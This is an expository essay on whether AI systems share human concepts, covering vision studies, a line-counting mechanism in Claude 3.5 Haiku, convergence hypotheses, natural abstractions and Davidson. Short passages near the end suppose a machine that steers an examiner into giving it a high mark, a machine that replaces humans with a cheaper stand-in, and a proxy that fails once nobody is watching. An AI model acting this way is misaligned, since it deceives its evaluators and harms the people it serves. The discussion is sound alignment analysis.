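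*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used a design that made such guessing harder. Participants could look at two nearly identical versions of one photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the researchers had altered one version to make networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck". They then asked participants which version looked more like a cat. Across three such experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people's choices agreed with the networks' labels roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In a control experiment, the second version carried a mirror image of the same alteration, which has little effect on networks, and people still leaned towards the version that fooled the networks. The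 smallest alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on the 255-step scale. People therefore share some of the networks' sensitivity to these patterns, but a pattern that reverses a network's answer has only a slight effect on people's choices.

### Images that only one network recognises

An adversarial example looks the same as the original image to people but different to a network. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studies the opposite case, pairs of images that look completely different to people but the same to a network. The paper borrows the word "metamer" from the study of colour, where it means physically different lights that a person can't tell apart.

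A network processes an image in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers called activations. Feather and colleagues recorded the activations at one stage for a natural photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. The later stages also matched, including the network's final answer. If the network had learned to ignore only the details that people ignore, people should still have been able to name the object in the adjusted image.

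People could usually recognise the images when the match was at an early stage of the network. When it was at a late stage, many of the images looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the study. Similarly, people couldn't identify words in the late-stage sounds from two speech-recognition networks. Images matched at the final stages were no easier to recognise when the network had learned without labels or had been trained in a way that reduced its texture bias. Training on adversarial examples made the images easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs.

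Other networks also failed to recognise most of the images that people failed to recognise. These quirks are therefore mostly specific to one network, unlike Ilyas's hidden features, which many networks share because they come from the data. A forecaster who knows the data might anticipate a shared feature, but would have to test the individual network to find its quirks. People are unlikely to encounter these noise images by accident, so the images reveal more about a network's inner workings than about its everyday mistakes.

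Researchers have not settled where in a network the mismatch lies. Feather and colleagues found that the images people found hardest to recognise came from the late stages. *MAME* (2026), which generated metamers with feedback from human viewers, instead found that people and networks agreed more closely on high-level features than on low-level ones.

### Which things belong together

A network can name every object in a photograph correctly and still group the objects in ways people would not. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* by asking people and networks to pick the odd one out of three images. Some sets mixed very different kinds of thing, some required fine distinctions within one kind, and some contained two members of one class and one of another. The scores below show how often the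 networks picked the same image as most people, where guessing would give 33%.

| Type of set | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different kinds | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks were good at telling classes apart, which is close to what many of them had been trained to do. They were worst at the broad divisions that people find obvious, such as that between animals and plants. One network represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds.

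Muttenthaler and colleagues largely corrected this with a modest amount of human data. They first adjusted one large vision network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices. They then used it to pick the odd one out in many sets of ImageNet photographs, and trained the other networks on those choices. The retrained networks represented lizards as similar to other animals. For distinctions between broad categories, they matched the majority's choice more often than individual people matched one another.

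The retraining also made the networks better at classifying images. They improved in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to learn each new class from a single example, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers. Human groupings therefore seem to be useful, at least for the tasks that people set. Two models that handle both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched human groupings about as well as the better vision networks did before retraining, or slightly better. Google has since replaced both models, but their results suggest that learning from language does not automatically produce human groupings of images.

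Some of the remaining errors arise after a model has registered what is in an image, when it produces an answer. People can judge the slant of a surface from the way its texture changes with distance, though they make consistent errors. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that models combining vision and language failed at this task, even though the visual parts of the four models it examined contained information that closely tracked the slant. The models went wrong in turning that information into words. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to register something.

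### Tokens and letters

A language model's input resembles human perception even less than a grid of pixels does. The model may receive the word "strawberry" as three numbers, one each for "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't contain the information that the fragment has five letters, two of them r's. A model can learn such facts only indirectly, for example from documents that spell words out.

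In 2024, users discovered that leading chatbots often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two. The task was harder for the models than for a human reader, a little like asking someone who has only heard a word how many pen strokes it takes to write. A model can get around this difficulty by first writing the word with spaces between the letters, which gives each letter its own token. Models that work through a problem in writing can do this, and current ones seldom make the mistake.

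### Finding the end of a line

Models have also learned to track some visual properties of text that their input, a list of token numbers, leaves out. Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a person can see when a line is nearly full. To predict the next line break, a model needs to know how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

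In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

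The model first estimates how many characters are already on the line. Components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, each make a rough estimate. They in effect count the tokens since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Their combined estimate is fairly accurate.

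Gurnee and colleagues found ten internal features that each become active over part of the range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. As the line of text gets longer, the model's internal state moves along a twisting curve in a space of about six dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing very large values. If the model instead stored the count as a single number, increasing along a straight line, it would have to either crowd 150 different counts together or use very large values.

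A similar curve represents the width of the earlier lines. Other attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the two align when the current line is nearly full. Each of these heads responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the next word.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's internal state. When they replaced the state for 42 characters with the state for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed to match the new count. When they deleted the counting information, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next.

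They also used the mechanism to design an illusion. The heads that attend to the last line break sometimes attend to the symbols "@@" instead, because in records of changes to computer code these symbols can mark a new place to count from. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. They could predict this error because they understood the mechanism. Human intuition would not have predicted it, since two "@" signs would not make an ordinary reader lose track of the margin.

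The team made little progress towards this understanding at first. The task made it obvious that the model had to count characters, but they looked for quantities that it didn't represent separately. They succeeded after an automatic method picked out features for them to examine. The model's solution resembles one in mice, which have "place cells" that respond at particular positions and "boundary cells" that respond at particular distances from a wall. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a follow-up on openly available models, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it handles line breaks.

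### What text teaches about the senses

Text also contains descriptions of what people see, smell and do. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much four models had learned from such descriptions. They asked the models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with existing ratings from thousands of people. Some scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body.

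The table gives correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none. Several of the figures come from the study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* GPT-3.5 was trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
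| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the general scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and movement scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no sign that the model did worse, but they found this in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. They suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge of it depends more on having a body.

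GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight, which suggests that the images helped. Google's models showed the same pattern more weakly. The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, though, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not published. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes in only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a better text model may recover much of the same knowledge from text alone.

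The ratings measure the models' knowledge of human experience. When the researchers asked a model how much it experienced something through its own senses, they got the reply that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. Such knowledge can still be substantial, just as people born blind know a good deal about colours from what others tell them.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated the words, the best one reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, not far below the estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. They also asked the models to list whatever a word brought to mind, sorted the answers into categories such as sensations, emotions and word associations, and compared how often each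 category came up for each word. On this task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the human ceiling was about 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better.

The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people. Part of this may be stylistic, since post-training teaches assistants to give tidy, dictionary-like answers. The models can supply much of the relevant knowledge on request, but they don't produce it unprompted when people would. A forecaster who only asked a model direct questions about human concepts would overestimate how closely its unprompted behaviour follows those concepts.

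### From perception to motives

In all these experiments, a system had to name, group, rate or continue something, but never to choose between outcomes it might favour. The results can help predict which things a system will confuse, but not its motives. Agents that perceive alike can have different motives, as the swindler and the social worker do.

Suppose two gardening robots use the network that represented lizards as similar to plants. The one that waters plants may water a lizard in the flower bed, and the one that pulls plants up may try to uproot it. Correcting the network would protect the lizard without changing either robot's aim.

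## Whether different learners form the same concepts

The argument for expecting surprises starts from the claim that a machine with different senses forms different concepts. Studies of particular networks give this claim mixed support. Ilyas and colleagues found that several network designs learned the same hidden features from the same photographs, but most of the quirks that Feather and colleagues found were each specific to one network. Some researchers theorize that capable learners will converge because they all model the same world. Others expect agreement only where learners share senses, data or tasks, in which case a machine built very differently from us would keep its own concepts.

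### Comparing networks by their neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by looking at which things each network represents as similar, because comparing them number by number rarely works. One network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in the first list has no counterpart in the second.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, counted shared neighbours. For each photograph i in a set, let N_A(i) be the k other photographs that network A represents most similarly to it, and let N_B(i) be the same list for network B. The score is the average, over all the photographs, of

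|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Each network has a list of the k nearest neighbours of each photograph, and the score is the average fraction of one network's list that also appears on the other's. If k is ten and two networks share three neighbours per photograph on average, they score 0.3. Two networks with identical lists score 1.

The method can also compare a vision network that receives photographs with a language model that receives only their captions. The score again counts the neighbours they share. Suppose the vision network places a photograph of a lighthouse near photographs of a harbour and a cliff. If the language model places the lighthouse's caption near the captions of those two photographs, the score goes up.

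### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks tended to share neighbours, while weak models resembled neither the strong ones nor each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The vision models that matched language models most closely had learned from pictures and captions together, and they matched less closely after further training to classify photographs.

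From this, Huh and colleagues conjectured that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and larger networks recover a better model of the things that cast them.

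They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer candidates. A larger network is also more likely to be capable of the best solution. Finally, networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, which should make large ones less likely to settle on elaborate solutions that other networks don't share. This last cause is the least certain if the networks have different senses, because which rule is simplest depends on how a sensor encodes its input, as it did for the two machines that sorted parcels by size.

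The hypothesis also has a mathematical argument behind it, for an idealised world. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and that every sensor gives each event its own reading, always the same one. A learner receives pairs of readings, some from nearby moments and some from random moments, and has to tell which are which. Huh and colleagues show that the best solution makes the similarity of two readings a and b equal, up to a constant, to

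log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

This measures how much more often a occurs near b than it occurs in general. If umbrellas appear in 2% of all moments but in 40% of moments near rain, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. A learner with a camera and a learner that reads words would both get about 3, because each image and each word stands for exactly one event, and the events occur together equally often for both learners. They therefore learn the same similarities.

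In a small test, Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are to one another, first from how often they occur together in photographs and then separately from language models trained on text. Both sets of estimates roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

The proof doesn't cover sensors that lose information, as real sensors do. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture may not convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that two learners can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. Consistent with this, language models in a preliminary test agreed more with vision models when the captions described the pictures in more detail. Huh and colleagues also concede that specialised systems may not converge, and that some of the convergence could arise simply because researchers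 often set out to build human-like systems.

The scores are low. The highest between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, meaning the two shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

### How much of the agreement is chance

A low score is easier to interpret next to the score that two unrelated networks would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected neighbour score for such networks is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore about sixteen times the chance level for a single comparison, though still far from full agreement.

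Other measures have a much higher chance level. Researchers often use global measures, which take account of the similarities between all pairs of items, and Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons these overstate how alike large networks are. The first is width, the number of values a network uses to describe each item. When that number is large compared with the number of items, even random descriptions show some overall resemblance, so wider networks look more alike. The second is depth, the number of layers, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 10 layers give 100 comparisons and two of 40 layers give 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to match well by chance.

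To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded, and converted each real score s, on a measure with a maximum of 1, into

max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes zero.

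They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, one common global measure rose steadily with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45 and they found no systematic rise. The correlation between the neighbour score and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. Large enough video models showed the same pattern.

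Gröger and colleagues also tested whether networks place neighbouring items at similar distances from each other, and found that they don't. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near one another and on little else. Two such networks are like maps that show the same houses next door to each other but differ in the lengths of the streets and the positions of the towns. Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that converged on the whole arrangement would also converge on which things are neighbours.

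Muttenthaler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared networks with people. The networks did well on neighbouring classes but badly on broad divisions. If a learner extends each lesson to nearby points on its map, then learners whose points have the same neighbours should generalise alike over short distances but may differ over long ones. Nobody has shown that the neighbour score predicts this, but it would fit the common experience that machines behave as expected on familiar cases and oddly on remote ones.

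*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of this kind cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network's internal state becomes active for every dog in a collection of pictures, it may represent dogs, or it may represent dogs and some other animal that the collection lacks. Two networks could therefore match on every picture and still have different concepts. The researcher who studies the network faces the same problem as with "green" and "grue". To find out what a network's representations stand for, the paper suggests looking at how the network uses them in tasks.

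### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues accept much of the evidence for agreement but explain it differently. In April 2026 they proposed that a system's umwelt determines its representations, so two systems agree to the extent that they developed under the same constraints, including their senses, surroundings, goals, bodies and energy supply. A network trained to distinguish dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has the better model of the world.

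On this account, today's vision and language models agree because people shaped both their training data and their design. People took the photographs, chose the subjects, named the categories and wrote the captions, and engineers borrowed parts of the networks' design from human vision. Bosch and colleagues conclude that researchers studying convergence may have examined only a small cluster of possible learners and wrongly generalised from it to all of them.

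The two hypotheses differ most over what remains when agreement ends.

| | Platonic view | Umwelt view |
|---|---|---|
| As learners get more data and capacity | They approach one shared representation | They form clusters according to their constraints |
| Differences between good learners | Errors, which should shrink | Often useful adaptations, which should last |
| A highly capable network trained on sonar for a bat's tasks | Comes to resemble today's vision and language models | Resembles them only where the tasks and inputs overlap |

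Bosch and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from biology. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of photoreceptor to our three, some migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and the way brain activity is connected in different species reflects the evolutionary distance between them. People also differ from one another, and long childhood experience with Pokémon appears to produce a dedicated region in the visual brain. These differences follow a pattern, which is hard to explain if they are only failures to reach a common optimum.

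The evidence from networks is more mixed. Texture bias is good evidence for the umwelt view, because it appears across many classifiers and changes with their training. But Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that started from different random parameters. Two such networks can have the same design, data and objective, and hence the same umwelt, so differences between them look like noise. Most of the quirks that Feather and colleagues found may also be noise of this kind.

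The umwelt view is also at some risk of fitting any result. Its proponents accept that a few representations may be universal and attribute these to constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level". Unless somebody lists the relevant constraints before measuring, any agreement between learners can count as overlap and any disagreement as a difference in umwelt.

To separate the views, Bosch and colleagues want researchers to sample learners whose data, senses and objectives are less human, such as ones that work by smell or echolocation. Finding that a sonar network did not represent colour would fit both views, because Huh and colleagues already accept that agreement is limited by how much information the networks' inputs share. A better experiment would record the same scenes with a camera and with sonar, train ever larger networks for unlike tasks, and compare them only on things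 that both sensors can detect, such as shape and distance. If corrected agreement kept rising with ability, that would favour the Platonic view. If it levelled off, and networks trained separately for the same task differed from the rest in the same ways, that would favour the umwelt view.

On both views, a model that learns from human material should form many human concepts. The views differ about what to expect from a machine like the warehouse robot, which senses its surroundings only through radio tags.

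### Natural abstractions

These studies look for agreement among trained networks. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of aligning AI with human aims, instead asks which concepts the world would lead any learner to form. The forum essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises his natural abstraction hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge on certain simple summaries of the world.

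John Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer who starts with the slightest error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The observer can still know the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth argues that these quantities are the best summary of the gas for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the chaos is in the gas and doesn't depend on the observer's mind.

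Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a definition. A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, such as two regions of the gas, and let Λ be a latent. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, either part tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
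2. **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out Λ, so we can still recover it if the other part is missing. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature comes close to meeting both. A thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

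The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural. In that case, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could in principle calculate the value of Alice's.

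The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, since knowing it makes them independent. If Alice's latent is redundant, it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is one of the things they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. The mediation condition allows Bob to use X₁ as his latent, in which case X₁ alone must determine Alice's latent. He could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too.

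### Two descriptions of a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the central step of the proof with a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times (X₁), and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Bob thinks about the coin in terms of its exact bias, while Alice thinks only about whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails.

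Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, because once he knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch doesn't help him predict the second. Alice's latent is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first.

The exceptions are coins close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only for coins with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53, which make up 6% of the possibilities. For them the uncertainty is about one bit, the amount in a single toss of a fair coin, so the average over all coins should be near 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

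The theorem still applies when there are small errors of this kind. Given Bob's latent, the uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Bob can therefore nearly always work out Alice's description from his own.

Alice cannot do the reverse, since "mostly heads" fits a bias of 0.7 as well as one of 0.9. Her latent fails the mediation condition because it leaves out information that the two batches share. If the first batch had 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second. The bias, stated to a sensible precision, is approximately natural because either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. If both agents described the coin by natural latents, each could translate the other's.

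This works only if the batches are large. One flip reveals very little about a coin's bias, so the bias is far from redundant across single flips.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but extracting it could take an extremely long calculation. When Bob uses the whole first batch as his latent, he satisfies the theorem with a list of 1,000 results and no concept of bias. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible but informal reasons, which are not part of the proof, to expect real learners to do better. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a learner with limited capacity has reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that any single part reveals, which suits a learner that must cope with missing inputs.

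Many things have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. *The Plan* also concedes that the theory shows which information a learner needs to pass on, but shows much less about how the learner will represent it or which laws connect the resulting concepts.

### When the agents observe different things

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some shared observations, divided into the same parts. They may also observe other things and disagree about those. This assumption matters a great deal for machines with unusual senses, and variations on the coin example show what happens without it.

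Suppose first that Alice sees only the first batch and Bob only the second. They have no flips in common, so the theorem no longer applies as stated. But if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each of them will usually estimate the bias to within about three percentage points, so they form nearly the same concept. The information about the bias is redundant because both batches contain it, much as an obstacle affects both the echoes a bat hears and the light a cat sees.

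Now suppose that both observe every flip, but Bob's sensor takes the flips two at a time and registers only whether they matched. With a bias of 0.7, two flips match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With a bias of 0.3, the probability is 0.3² + 0.7², which is also 0.58. Bob can learn how lopsided the coin is but never which side it favours. His concept, the matching rate, is approximately natural for the things he observes, and Alice can calculate it from hers, but he can't calculate hers from it. If the two biases were equally likely to begin with, he still lacks exactly one bit of information about the bias.

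So the result holds across different senses as long as each sense carries information about the quantity in question. The Platonic proof had the same weakness, since it required every sensor to give each event a distinct reading. An engineer can check whether a machine's sensors meet this condition for a given concept. The warehouse robot's tag reader detects the position of the stock, so the robot and its supervisors can share that concept, but the reader provides no information about an untagged coat.

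### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

How frightening a powerful machine would be depends partly on whether Wentworth's hypothesis is true. In his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he concludes that the smallest change that would turn his beliefs into Eliezer Yudkowsky's is giving up natural abstraction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are not built from our concepts and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

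Wentworth considers what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into a machine's own terms. Nobody could reliably give the machine an instruction, because it could not represent what the words mean. A machine that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that version but took fewer resources. Wentworth would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable in such a world. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

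Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his earlier statement. He expects a machine's concepts to overlap with ours where they serve purely to predict nature, and would not be surprised to find it thinking about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example of a reflective concept is being "easy to understand". A machine that doesn't experience effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He regards human values as heavily reflective, so on his view they are among the concepts a machine is least likely to share.

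Any observer with a suitable sensor can find the coin's bias, but how easy something is to understand depends on the mind as well as the thing. The disagreement is about concepts of the second kind. One reply to Yudkowsky points out that human minds are also part of the world, so a machine that has to predict people has reason to represent what they value and what they find easy. About a year and a half later, in the replies to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth similarly suggested that a machine might well have the concept "easy for a human to understand", but would use it to predict us and would not apply it to itself as we do. This seems right, and it means that we can find a human concept inside a machine and still know little about how the machine uses it.

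Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give a machine any goal its makers intend, even one the machine can represent. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect it to either. So both doubt that ordinary training would do this, even though they disagree about concepts.

### The machine that thinks in quantum fields

Several readers asked how a highly capable machine could lack human concepts, since it would need them to talk to us. Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth replied with the extreme example of a machine that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields, the basic objects of modern particle physics. Its model contains people, since people are made of these fields, but the machine never uses the concept of a person. To answer an exam question, it simulates the physical effects of each possible answer and picks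 the one that leads the examiner to write down a high mark.

This machine is like Bob when he uses the entire first batch as his latent. Its state contains all the information, so human concepts are functions of that state, but the machine doesn't use them in its thinking. Translatability in the theorem's sense therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will interpret an instruction as we meant it.

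One reader objected that the machine could translate for us. If the task were to improve a company in a way its owners would accept, the machine could predict what they would say about any proposal. Another replied that this works as long as there are real owners to predict. During training, the machine learns to match the answers of people who are there. Later it has to act when nobody is judging, and "what they would accept" must then refer to something in its own model. It may have learned to predict the owners' opinions, or the sound waves in one part of their office. The two matched throughout training, but they no longer match once the office is empty.

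The usual safeguard is to test a machine on examples held back from training. This test would not reveal the fault if people had also been present to supply the answer to every held-back example, which is the same difficulty the fruit grader's owner had.

One weakness of the example, which its defenders accept, is that no computer could simulate an office at the level of quantum fields. Any real machine has to use summaries, and the argument for natural abstraction is that there are few good ones. A related reply is that a machine with no access to human concepts could not read our science books. It would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment, which would make it far less dangerous at first. If it could learn our concept of an electron from those books, it could probably learn our concept of a promise too, though it would not necessarily care about keeping promises.

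A more troubling objection to natural abstraction in the same discussion is that powerful machines may not share our concepts, even though they will understand people perfectly well. Human concepts allow some error in prediction, and a machine that aims for much less error may need different ones, as physicists did when they replaced solid bodies with atoms. Perhaps every set of concepts that is accurate enough differs greatly from ours. Capable machines might then converge on one another while moving away from us. The rising scores between vision and language models don't rule this out, because they compare machines with machines, and those machines learned mostly from material that people made.

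## Whether a machine can have concepts that people lack

If machines do move away from human concepts as they improve, predicting them will depend on whether people can learn or at least use the new ones. Learnable concepts are ones that people haven't formed yet but could. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of a virus, but schoolchildren now learn it. Wordless concepts are ones that people can locate and use but can't put into words. Many of us recognise a relative's footsteps on the stairs, for example, but couldn't say how they differ from anyone else's. There may also be unreachable concepts, which no person could grasp however good the teaching. A dog can't learn what a mortgage is, and people might be in the same position with some of a machine's concepts.

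### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. He took having a set of concepts to go together with having a language, so he asked whether there could be a language that we could not translate at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To treat a creature's noises as language, we must suppose that it means something by them and believes something.
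2. We can't work out what it means without assuming something about what it believes, and we can't work out what it believes without knowing what it means.
3. The only way in is to assume that most of its beliefs are true by our own standards, and to match its sentences to the circumstances in which it utters them.
4. If this works, we have translated the language, and the creature shares most of our concepts. If it fails completely, we have no reason to think that the noises were language.

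Davidson argued that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and we have to translate the sentence to state that condition. He therefore rejected the idea that the creature's sentences could be true even though we can't translate them.

He also doubted that we could clearly identify a partial failure. If a speaker applies their word for "fish" to whales, they may have a wider concept than ours, or our concept and a false belief about whales. We can often redescribe a difference in concepts as a difference in beliefs.

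Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give two replies. First, we might see that a machine was sorting objects intelligently even though none of our categories matched its groupings. Second, Davidson's method works only on something that has beliefs, desires or rational action, and a machine might have none of these. They add that people build such machines to serve human desires, so we may be able to interpret a machine through its relations to us.

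The reply about sorting is convincing, but it describes only a partial failure of translation, since we must already share enough with the machine to recognise the objects and see that it is sorting them. The reply about beliefs could also help Davidson. If a machine has no beliefs, he could say that its states have no meaning, and so are not alien concepts either. But a forecaster can leave that question open. If a concept is just a reusable internal state, researchers can find one by experiment before anybody translates it. Even if Davidson's argument limits what we can call meaning, an untranslated state could still drive the machine's behaviour.

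### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else into a machine, which identifies a crucial factor. It finds this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might fit none of our categories.

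One remedy is bridging, in which people look for a concept of their own that corresponds to the machine's. The match need not be exact, just as a description of a painting can convey part of what the painting shows while leaving out much of it. Two concepts may also correspond because they have similar uses. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean the same thing, but a listener who treats one as the other will seldom make a mistake.

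The other remedy is integration, in which people acquire the machine's concept. They could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the machine detects when its red light flashes". This is easy but gives them only a label, since they still need the machine to identify gloobish things. Cappelen and Dever want the word to stand for the feature itself, as our other words do, but are unsure what this would take. People often acquire a word's meaning by deferring to experts, but deferring may involve respecting someone's knowledge, and a machine may not have knowledge in that sense. Cappelen and Dever also mention a more practical route, which is to learn the category from examples.

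### How alien a language could be

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Matti Eklund separates three ways a machine's language might differ from ours. It might have words like "grue", which sort things oddly but work like ordinary words. It might build sentences from parts that are neither names nor descriptions. Or its nearest equivalent of a sentence might have no truth conditions and instead work as, say, an instruction for adjusting probabilities.

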